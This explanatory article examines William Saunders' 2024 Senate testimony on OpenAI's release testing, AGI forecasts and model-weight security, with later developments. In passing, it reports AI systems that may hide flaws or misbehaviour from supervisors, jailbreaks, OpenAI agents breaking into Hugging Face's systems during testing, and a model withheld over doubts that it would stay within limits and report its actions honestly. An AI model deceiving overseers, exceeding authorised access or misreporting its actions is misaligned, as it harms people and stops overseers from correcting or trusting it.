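# William Saunders' September 2024 Senate testimony on OpenAI's safety practices

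## The witness, the hearing and his forecast of AGI

William Saunders is a machine learning researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2024. On September 17, 2024, he testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee about how the company handled the risks of its technology. He told the senators that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, that hundreds of its engineers could have stolen its most advanced models, and that employees need legal protection if they speak up about dangers they see. He also forecast that machines able to do most human jobs might be only three years away. Much of the urgency of his other claims depends on this forecast, because careless releases and weak security matter more as systems become more capable.

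Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Saunders used OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." His field, alignment, is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Model weights, also central to the testimony, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

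### Saunders' career

Before joining OpenAI, Saunders earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and at Ought, a research nonprofit, according to *William Saunders*, his staff page at METR, the AI evaluation group he later joined. His Alignment Forum profile, also titled *William Saunders*, describes three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which became the Superalignment team. He first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people cannot easily check, and helped develop a technique in which one language model points out mistakes in another's output. He then built a method for using language models to explain features, the internal patterns of other language models, and finally managed four people whose work led to a public tool, the "transformer debugger." He resigned on February 15, 2024, three months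 before OpenAI dissolved the team. Neither release testing nor computer security appears among his duties, so he spoke about those subjects as a well-placed colleague rather than as the person in charge.

He had spoken publicly for some months before the hearing. In June 2024 he signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former AI company employees asked for freedom to raise concerns, and discussed it in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). On another podcast that summer he said he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI," a phrase Tangermann repeated in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In August he and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published a letter criticizing the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would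 have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. (Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days after the hearing.) On August 30 he published an essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*, under his forum name, William_S.

After the hearing he worked at METR, which now lists him as former staff. He and 21 co-authors wrote RE-Bench, a test that compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of scientific research, still cites it. In April 2025 he and eleven other former OpenAI employees, whose names NBC San Diego printed, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. The court denied it because the brief made factual assertions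 and did not help with the legal issues then before the court, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

### The hearing and the statement

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. They had already drafted a framework for AI legislation, with licenses for high-risk development, an independent oversight body and liability for harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives the session's subtitle as "Insiders' Perspectives." Hawley explained the choice of witnesses by saying that executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in their predictions. Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses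 together. Any of them could have been prosecuted for a knowingly false statement of fact, but an oath does little to constrain forecasts.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, and wrote that she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." David Evan Harris had worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, and said that neither team still existed. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, said that safety staff lose out on promotion because nobody can prove that a harm they prevented would have happened. These accounts come from *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record published the day after the hearing.

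*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), submitted to the subcommittee, consists of his short speech and an appendix containing the Right to Warn letter. Saunders opened with his AGI forecast, then warned that such systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone create a new biological weapon. He argued that testing might miss such abilities and that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor." He said its internal security had long left its best models open to theft by its own engineers. He added that nobody yet knew how to keep an AGI system under control, and that the team assigned to find out had lost its leaders after a struggle for resources. He expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, but doubted that it would be ready in time. Since every company in the industry faced the same incentives, he asked for legislation to provide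 a clear government contact and legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after release with the results shared, and an independent oversight organization. He wrote that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI."

He read this text nearly word for word, but a few changes affect the meaning. He wrote that "hundreds of other engineers" could bypass the company's access controls, but aloud he said "hundreds of other employees," a wider group. "Deployment over rigor" became "speed of deployment over rigor," a more specific complaint, because a company can release products without rushing them. He wrote that the public and the scientific community must share in decisions about risk, but aloud he named only the public. The transcript has plain errors (OpenAI's o1 model appears as "GPT-01"), so the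 written text is the safer source where the two overlap. His answers to the senators' questions are not in the written statement, so quotations from them come from the transcript.

### Three years, and ten percent

Saunders made two predictions that afternoon about different events. In his prepared text, he noted "significant gaps to close" and then called it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years." This is an early bound to which he attached no probability, and it is compatible with thinking that AGI will most likely take much longer.

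At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that, after thinking it over, he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" emerging within about three years at 10% or more. He said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms, but added that "it's probably going to be longer," perhaps five years or ten. His estimate is for the emergence of a dangerous system, whether or not it causes a catastrophe or qualifies as AGI. Earlier in the hearing, his examples of catastrophic risk were models that help novices make biological weapons or that conduct unprecedented cyberattacks, and a model could do either without being able to do most jobs.

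The start of the three-year period is also a little uncertain, because Saunders spoke of the 10% estimate in the past tense and tied it to his decision to leave. If the estimate dates from his resignation, its three years end around February 2027, while the period in his AGI statement, counted from the hearing, ends in September 2027.

The Decoder headlined its report *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, followed by "Ex-OpenAI employee warns US Senate." The article quotes Saunders' full sentence, including the word "plausible," but omits his 10% estimate and his remark that AGI would probably take longer. Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal had also left out the longer estimates when he told the room that "one to three years has been the latest prediction." Minutes later, Toner said that many people in the companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought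 it could be as close as one to three.

A forecast of at least 10% is also hard to score. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If it happens, the evidence favors the first forecast by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by only 1.1 to one. We would therefore learn very little about whether Saunders judged well if AGI had not arrived by February 2027. He used the forecast to argue that a company facing such odds should do "as much work as possible" to prepare, and that argument holds even if AGI never arrives.

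### The olympiad medal

To show how fast the field was moving, Saunders compared OpenAI's new o1 model with himself. In high school he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He wrote that o1, announced five days before the hearing, "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" and had outperformed him.

This overstates what OpenAI had reported. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that OpenAI built from o1 and trained further for programming. The model competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. That score depended on a method for choosing which of its many candidate programs to submit; OpenAI estimated that choosing at random would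 have yielded 156 points.

The gold-medal result came from a separate experiment in which OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The model scored 362.14, above the gold threshold. No human contestant gets that many tries, and a system that does can succeed by producing one correct program among thousands. The model could therefore generate gold-level solutions, but its result under contest rules showed that it could not yet reliably pick them out.

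Saunders' claim to the Senate was wrong when he made it, but he was right about the direction of progress, and the claim would have been right a year later. On simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, OpenAI placed its earlier GPT-4o model in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1 in the 89th and the specially trained version in the 93rd. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* that an OpenAI system reached a gold-level score at the 2025 olympiad, even with the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the human contestants. This time the company used general-purpose models without training one for the event.

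### The forecast in December 2026

Less than two years after the hearing, OpenAI began to talk as though the forecast had come true. At the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026). His remarks were more guarded in the fuller account by Siegler (2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

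OpenAI's definition of AGI requires both autonomy and superiority to humans at "most economically valuable work." Autonomy is the easier of the two to grant. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) considered Astra a major advance in agency and computer use but found no public evidence that it was superior at that work, and called it "proto-AGI." The second requirement is also hard to test, because the definition does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of task, or whether physical labor counts. Saunders described AGI as systems that could "do most jobs that humans can do," which suggests a broad reading, and nobody has shown that any system meets the requirement on that reading.

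OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once included a procedure for settling whether AGI had been reached. A declaration of AGI had contractual consequences, and an independent expert panel was to verify it. Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the clause through its revisions, quotes a joint statement of February 2026 in which the companies left the definition and process unchanged. By September, Brockman had told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. That leaves the question to public argument, which is confused. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes a technical term whose meaning has slipped, and the Australian specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed the company's announcement.

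By a strict standard, AGI had not demonstrably arrived by December 2026, when Saunders' three years had nine months left. But he had claimed only that AGI was plausible in that time, and that claim has held up well. A company president with a product to sell is a poor judge of whether AGI has arrived. Bauschard had no such product, and the dispute he joined was about whether a model already on sale counted as AGI.

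### Did it matter whether AGI was coming?

The four witnesses agreed on the need for regulation but disagreed about AGI. Toner said the biggest gap between insiders and the public was over AGI, which outsiders hear as science fiction or marketing and the leading companies treat as "an entirely serious goal." She did not claim to know how long it would take. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, she said it depended on how fast its research moved, and that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

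Mitchell rejected the question. She said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, though she could make sense of a system that does well at many tasks that matter to people. She also thought the pursuit of AGI "might be inherently problematic" because researchers lose the ability to study properly how inputs lead to outputs when a machine is meant for everything. They can do this with a model built for one specified task because it stays within a known domain.

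Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI's arrival "might not be that important for you." Harris, who worked on bias and election deepfakes, had attended conferences held by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of researchers who feared that AI might end the human species. He found almost no disagreement about policy between them and people who worked on issues like his. Both groups wanted liability, licensing, registration and some way to tell where content came from. Shortly before closing the hearing, Blumenthal told Harris that he was "absolutely right."

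This was shrewd politics, and largely true of the items on Harris's list, but it fits Saunders' proposals less well. Saunders wanted companies to secure their models against foreign governments before anyone knew what the models could do, and he favored rules that take effect only when tests find a dangerous capability. Neither proposal does much about deepfakes or biased software, and how much to spend on each proposal depends on how soon one expects a dangerous system. Mitchell's advice implies a third approach, building different machines.

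Her doubts get a fuller academic treatment in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach coded some 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI promises tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it in the national interest. She argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators repeated them without the qualifications. The result was a case for light regulation, with little attention to present harms.

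It is unclear how well this describes the sixth hearing, since Leach quotes none of its witnesses. Her appendix labels Saunders "Formerly Tech Industry" and Toner "Academia, formerly Tech Industry," but it labels Harris "Academia, formerly Civil Society," omitting his five years at Facebook and Meta. She counts 21 witnesses in the description of her method but 16 in the analysis. Only eight of the 21 in the appendix carry the tech industry label alone, which is weak support for her statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry." The analysis also does not consider whether someone who has quit a company in protest still speaks for its interests.

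All four insiders wanted binding rules, the opposite of what Leach's account would predict. Toner called competition with China an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate," and Saunders argued that the same rivalry called for stricter security. Child abuse imagery and election deepfakes, both present harms, took up a good part of the afternoon. Leach's criticism does apply to a premise that Saunders shared with his former employer. He took his definition of AGI from OpenAI and cited OpenAI's contest result as evidence of progress, describing it more favorably than the company had. He also told the senators that "the stuff is coming down the road," whether in three years or ten, which fits Leach's theme of inevitability, though he used it to argue for regulation.

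## His claim that OpenAI put deployment ahead of safety testing

Saunders made this charge in half a sentence of his written statement and gave no example. He explained how it happened when Blumenthal later asked whether AI companies reward their staff for safety or for getting to market first. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replied that OpenAI would often set a release date, start telling customers that it would ship by then, and only afterwards decide how much safety work to do. He said that amount was "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship" and was subject to office politics.

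If a company sets a release date before deciding what safety tests a model must pass, testers get only the time left before that date, and a result that calls for more work threatens a promise to customers. This can happen even if the company skips no tests. A bad result would instead delay the release if the company set the test requirements first.

Toner (2024) described the same practice in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, before she heard Saunders' answer. She wrote that some companies fit in whatever safety work they can before a set launch date, when a clear safety bar ought to determine the date. She explained that the science of measuring AI risk is so immature that companies have no clear idea how much testing is enough. Without a definite standard for "safe enough", the launch date tends to take priority. She did not name OpenAI in that passage, though her next lines drew on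 her time on its board.

### Why it would matter more later

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating how dangerous a model is and setting the safeguards each rating requires. The version in force in 2024 had four ratings, from low to critical, and allowed the company to release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI was not ready for high-risk models. A hurried test of a weak model does little harm because the company can usually fix what it missed after release, but a fix may come too late if testers overlook a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

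He also pointed to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get a model past its restrictions, which he said worked on every AI system at the time. A high-risk model would have many legitimate users, so OpenAI would have to serve them while refusing the few who wanted a weapon, using safeguards that people had always managed to break.

Longer testing would not solve the problem Saunders considered hardest. He wrote that supervisors train current systems by "giving them a reward when they appear to be doing the right thing." When people can check a system's work, what appears right usually is right. But if a model writes a program too long for its supervisors to follow, a sound program and one with a well-hidden flaw earn the same reward. If hiding flaws is easier than avoiding them, training favors hiding them. Saunders feared systems that could manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior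 until deployed." Such a system would behave well in tests however long they lasted. He therefore wanted new methods of training and supervision as well as rigorous testing. Finding those methods had been the Superalignment team's job.

### The biological finding

Saunders called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had overstated o1's olympiad result, but this claim was close to OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI described the ability in almost the same words in the o1 system card, the report on tests and risks it published with the model in September 2024. It rated o1 medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It had rated GPT-4o low for biological threats, which supports the word "first."

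Saunders left out OpenAI's qualifications, which were that the added risk was limited because experts already know much of what they would need, and that the model could not give novices the hands-on laboratory skills they lacked. OpenAI treated the finding as an early sign of what later models might do. The example also fits poorly with a charge of careless testing, since OpenAI's testers looked for the ability, found it and published the result. Saunders argued that a less careful test of a later model could miss a more dangerous one.

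Within a year, in July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology, the next level up, which covers meaningful help to novices. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitors to catch what got through. A month later it took the same approach with GPT-5.

By then OpenAI had rewritten the framework. The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings, so an ability like o1's would no longer receive one. Saunders had told the Senate that competition shaped safety decisions, and the new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the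 change.

### What other insiders reported

When Blumenthal asked Toner what she had meant by fragile guardrails, she gave two examples, both already public. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without getting its approval. The second example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside OpenAI later raised concerns that the company had been unable to fully meet its safety commitments.

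In the India release, the launch took priority over a safety process, but it was Microsoft that decided to go ahead. GPT-4o fits Saunders' account much better. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Toner had left the board six months before the launch and Saunders had resigned three months before, so neither witness saw the clearest known case from the inside.

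Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," and Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted the last two words in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. At the hearing, Blumenthal read out another of Leike's posts, about a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed with it. Saunders did, but he was hardly an independent judge, because Leike had been his manager for much of his time at the company and he had already complained of "newer, shinier products" on a podcast that summer, as Tangermann reported. Leike had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

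The dispute over computing power is easier to check than a complaint about culture. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported that the team never received it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. This supports Saunders' statement that the team's leaders and many key researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed." It is weaker evidence about release testing, since a company could deny resources to long-term research and still test each product thoroughly. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo complained more broadly that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized."

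### Testing time and David Robinson's resignation

Later reporting on testing time is consistent with Saunders' claim. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation could explain a good part of it, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

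David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, knew the release process better than Saunders did. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework then in force, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

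The departing safety staffer added that his former colleagues worked hard and tried to choose well, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage. This strongly supports Saunders, because the staffer stayed more than two years longer and his job was to document the safety of releases. 凤凰网 reported that some online commenters wanted people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold or have sold. That is a fair request, although an employee who still owns shares has a financial reason to keep quiet.

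Saunders had asked Congress for laws, while Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of backup that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He thought particular rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. The two positions are closer than they look, since nuclear plants developed their habits under regulators who could shut them down.

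Saunders' phrase "deployment over rigor" also does not quite describe one of Robinson's main examples. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, before any release, while OpenAI was still finding out what they could do.

### What counts in OpenAI's favor

Saunders said that OpenAI had "pioneered aspects of this testing." Hawley read Toner a 2023 assurance to the subcommittee from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company tests extensively and brings in outside experts before any release. Toner allowed that this could be accurate. "The question is how much is enough?" she said, and who decides, under what incentives. Altman's description would fit a company that involves its safety team from the first design or one that hands the team a finished product two weeks before the deadline.

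On September 16, 2024, the day before the hearing, OpenAI announced changes to its Safety and Security Committee, which it had formed in May with Altman as a member. The new version was a board committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This directly addressed Saunders' complaint by giving that power to people outside management. But they were still OpenAI directors, and he wanted oversight from outside the company.

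Two years later, OpenAI did abandon its planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

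This decision is the strongest evidence against Saunders' claim as a description of OpenAI today. OpenAI put test results ahead of its schedule, and the fault was close to the kind of deception he had warned about. But the decision followed the Hugging Face break-in and weeks of public alarm, when a bad launch might have hurt OpenAI more than a late one. It also isn't evidence of how the company behaved when he worked there. And in August OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

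In a reply to Robinson that Constantin took from Bloomberg, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Saunders had told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving," but he doubted whether the improvement would come in time. The cancelled launch suggests that some of it was real.

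### Outside testing and the innovation objection

Saunders asked Congress to require safety testing of AI models by people outside the companies that build them. Weeks before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models for testing before and after deployment. Toner welcomed the agreement but said its value would depend on the timing and on what the testers could see. Mitchell liked having an independent check on companies' claims about their products, though she worried that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse a model.

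Under Saunders' plan, further requirements would apply only once tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Developers of harmless models would avoid most of the burden, and everyone would know the rules before spending billions of dollars on a system. But if a rushed test misses a dangerous ability, the requirements never take effect. The duty to test properly therefore has to come first, and a company with a launch date to meet should not be the one to judge whether it has tested properly.

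Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal raised the common objection that regulation slows innovation and helps foreign competitors. Saunders answered that a large disaster would do the industry more harm, as Chernobyl had done to nuclear power. Toner conceded that clumsy rules can inhibit innovation, but said that banks developed better card security after regulators made them pay for credit card fraud. She added that people avoid products they distrust, which costs AI companies revenue they could spend on research. Harris noted that the companies' own chief executives had called for regulation while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken every bill. Mitchell suggested that government set goals, such as privacy or security, and let researchers work out how to meet them. She warned that rules about methods could backfire. A ban on inferring gender, for instance, might stop developers from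 checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

These answers show that regulation need not stifle innovation, but nobody at the hearing estimated what mandatory testing would cost or how long it would delay a release. Toner's bank example concerns liability, which leaves a company free to choose its own precautions. Testing before release is closer to drug approval, a comparison Blumenthal made, and drug approval is slow and expensive. Saunders had the best reply to this concern because his plan would apply the heavier requirements only to the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

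### From framework to bill

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped to have legislative text for his and Hawley's framework "very, very shortly." A year later, in September 2025, the two senators introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is narrower than the framework and concentrates on testing. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they take part. The bill defines those systems by the computing power used to train them, whereas Saunders wanted requirements to depend on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure and developers know it before any test, but it is a less precise indicator of danger.

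The bill got its biggest push when another researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning set off a wider debate about AI safety, according to Сизов (2026) in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. Within a week of the warnings from Coxon and other insiders, members of both parties were promoting new and existing AI proposals, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their proposal, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and citing the recent attacks by rogue AI agents.

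House Speaker Mike Johnson responded that Congress should "not smother American innovation," an objection Blumenthal had raised two years earlier. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, which left no prospect of a law before then. President Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX." At the end of September, AI executives met Trump and signed a nonbinding pledge to adopt more safety measures.

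Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a rival bill to S. 2938. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the terms from a Reuters report in mid-September, before the senators had published any text. The senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

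## His claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously" but had not made its internal security a priority. He wrote that while he worked there, the company went through "long periods of time where there were vulnerabilities." He said these would have allowed "me or hundreds of other engineers at the company to bypass ..." the technical limits on which files and systems each employee can reach, and "steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4."

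Saunders makes several claims in this sentence: flaws existed, they stayed open for a long time, they let staff get around the access controls, and hundreds of engineers could have used them. His word "bypass" describes staff who could reach the weights without permission, which means that OpenAI could not enforce its own access limits. This is different from the risk that researchers with permission to use a model will abuse it. Saunders, an alignment researcher, included himself, so the flaws presumably did not take a professional hacker to exploit.

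Saunders did not claim that anyone stole a model. He also did not name a flaw, give dates or tell the senators whether OpenAI had fixed the problems by the time he left. No senator asked him for details during the questioning. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* repeated the charge without a reply from the company. A detailed description of an open flaw would help thieves, so there was an innocent reason to be vague. But the lack of detail leaves outsiders with only his sworn testimony and whatever indirect evidence they can find.

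### Research speed against security

In May 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that a model has to be online to be useful, whether to ChatGPT's customers or to researchers, and that this exposes it to attack, as The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported. Researchers also retrain models, test them and look inside them, as Saunders had to for his work on features. The weights can be stolen from any machine that holds a copy, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that some copies were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

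Protecting the weights hinders these people's work. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to load a model has to wait for it, and one who can use the model only through a restricted program can't run experiments the program doesn't support. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was therefore reluctant to adopt security measures that would give researchers extra work or slow them down.

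The conflict may be less severe than this suggests. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, for a study of how to protect model weights. It found that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read the whole file. A company can therefore let researchers run a model through an interface that makes copying difficult. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. By the stricter view, "hundreds" of engineers would be far too many even if all of them had permission.

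### What a thief would gain

A company can limit the harm its model does by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, closing accounts and, as a last resort, switching the model off. Someone who stole the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could avoid the monitoring, train away the refusals and keep the model running. The thief would still need computers and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

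Harris told Blumenthal at the hearing that when companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download, "you never get them back," which is also true of stolen weights.

Saunders was most worried that a foreign government would steal models "before we understand that they're dangerous." Companies learn what a new model can do by testing it, so a thief could have a dangerous model before its developer knew it was dangerous. America and the other country would then each fear what the other might do with it. He concluded that nobody can keep a lead without being very careful about security. If he was right, a company that neglects security to stay ahead of China may let China steal its research.

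GPT-4 was a weak example of this danger. In mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that theft of her company's latest model would probably not do great harm to society, and Meta was giving its own models away. Losing GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI's business more than the public. Saunders' claim matters because a company may keep the same habits when it builds more dangerous models, and OpenAI now has one. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

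### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in spring 2024, had also complained about its security in an internal memo. He considered it "egregiously insufficient to protect against the theft of model weights" or important technical secrets by foreign actors. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarized his account of what followed, which he gave on a podcast in June 2024. He said that colleagues and some of the company's leaders mostly called the memo helpful. A few weeks later, a major security incident prompted him to send it to board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was a major reason. The company also accused him of sharing a sensitive document with outside researchers, which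 he denied.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation." She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, but did not say whether these included his view of its security.

Aschenbrenner's account partly corroborates Saunders. He was writing specifically about model weights, he worked at OpenAI during part of the same period, and Bourgeois confirmed that he had raised concerns. But he was worried about foreign spies and did not say that hundreds of colleagues could get past the access controls. The two men had also worked on the same team, so they may have relied on the same knowledge.

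### The 2023 breach

The incident behind Aschenbrenner's message to the board became public in July 2024. Early in 2023, a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer information had been lost. Fortune (2024) covered both the breach and a separate flaw in an OpenAI app, which the company fixed by encrypting users' conversations.

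The breach shows a similar weakness but does not corroborate the theft claim. The hacker was an outsider who took know-how, while Saunders was talking about employees stealing weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND treats protecting know-how as a separate problem because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. OpenAI could therefore lose know-how even if its weights were perfectly secure.

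OpenAI kept the breach from the public for more than a year, so the lack of public reports of stolen weights, or of the flaws Saunders described, is poor evidence that there were none.

The same report also discussed the risk from insiders. Federal and California laws forbid OpenAI from rejecting applicants because of their nationality. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the newspaper that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" but conceded that this "comes with some risks." Because OpenAI hires from everywhere, it has to rely on its access controls, which Saunders said had failed.

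### RAND's security levels

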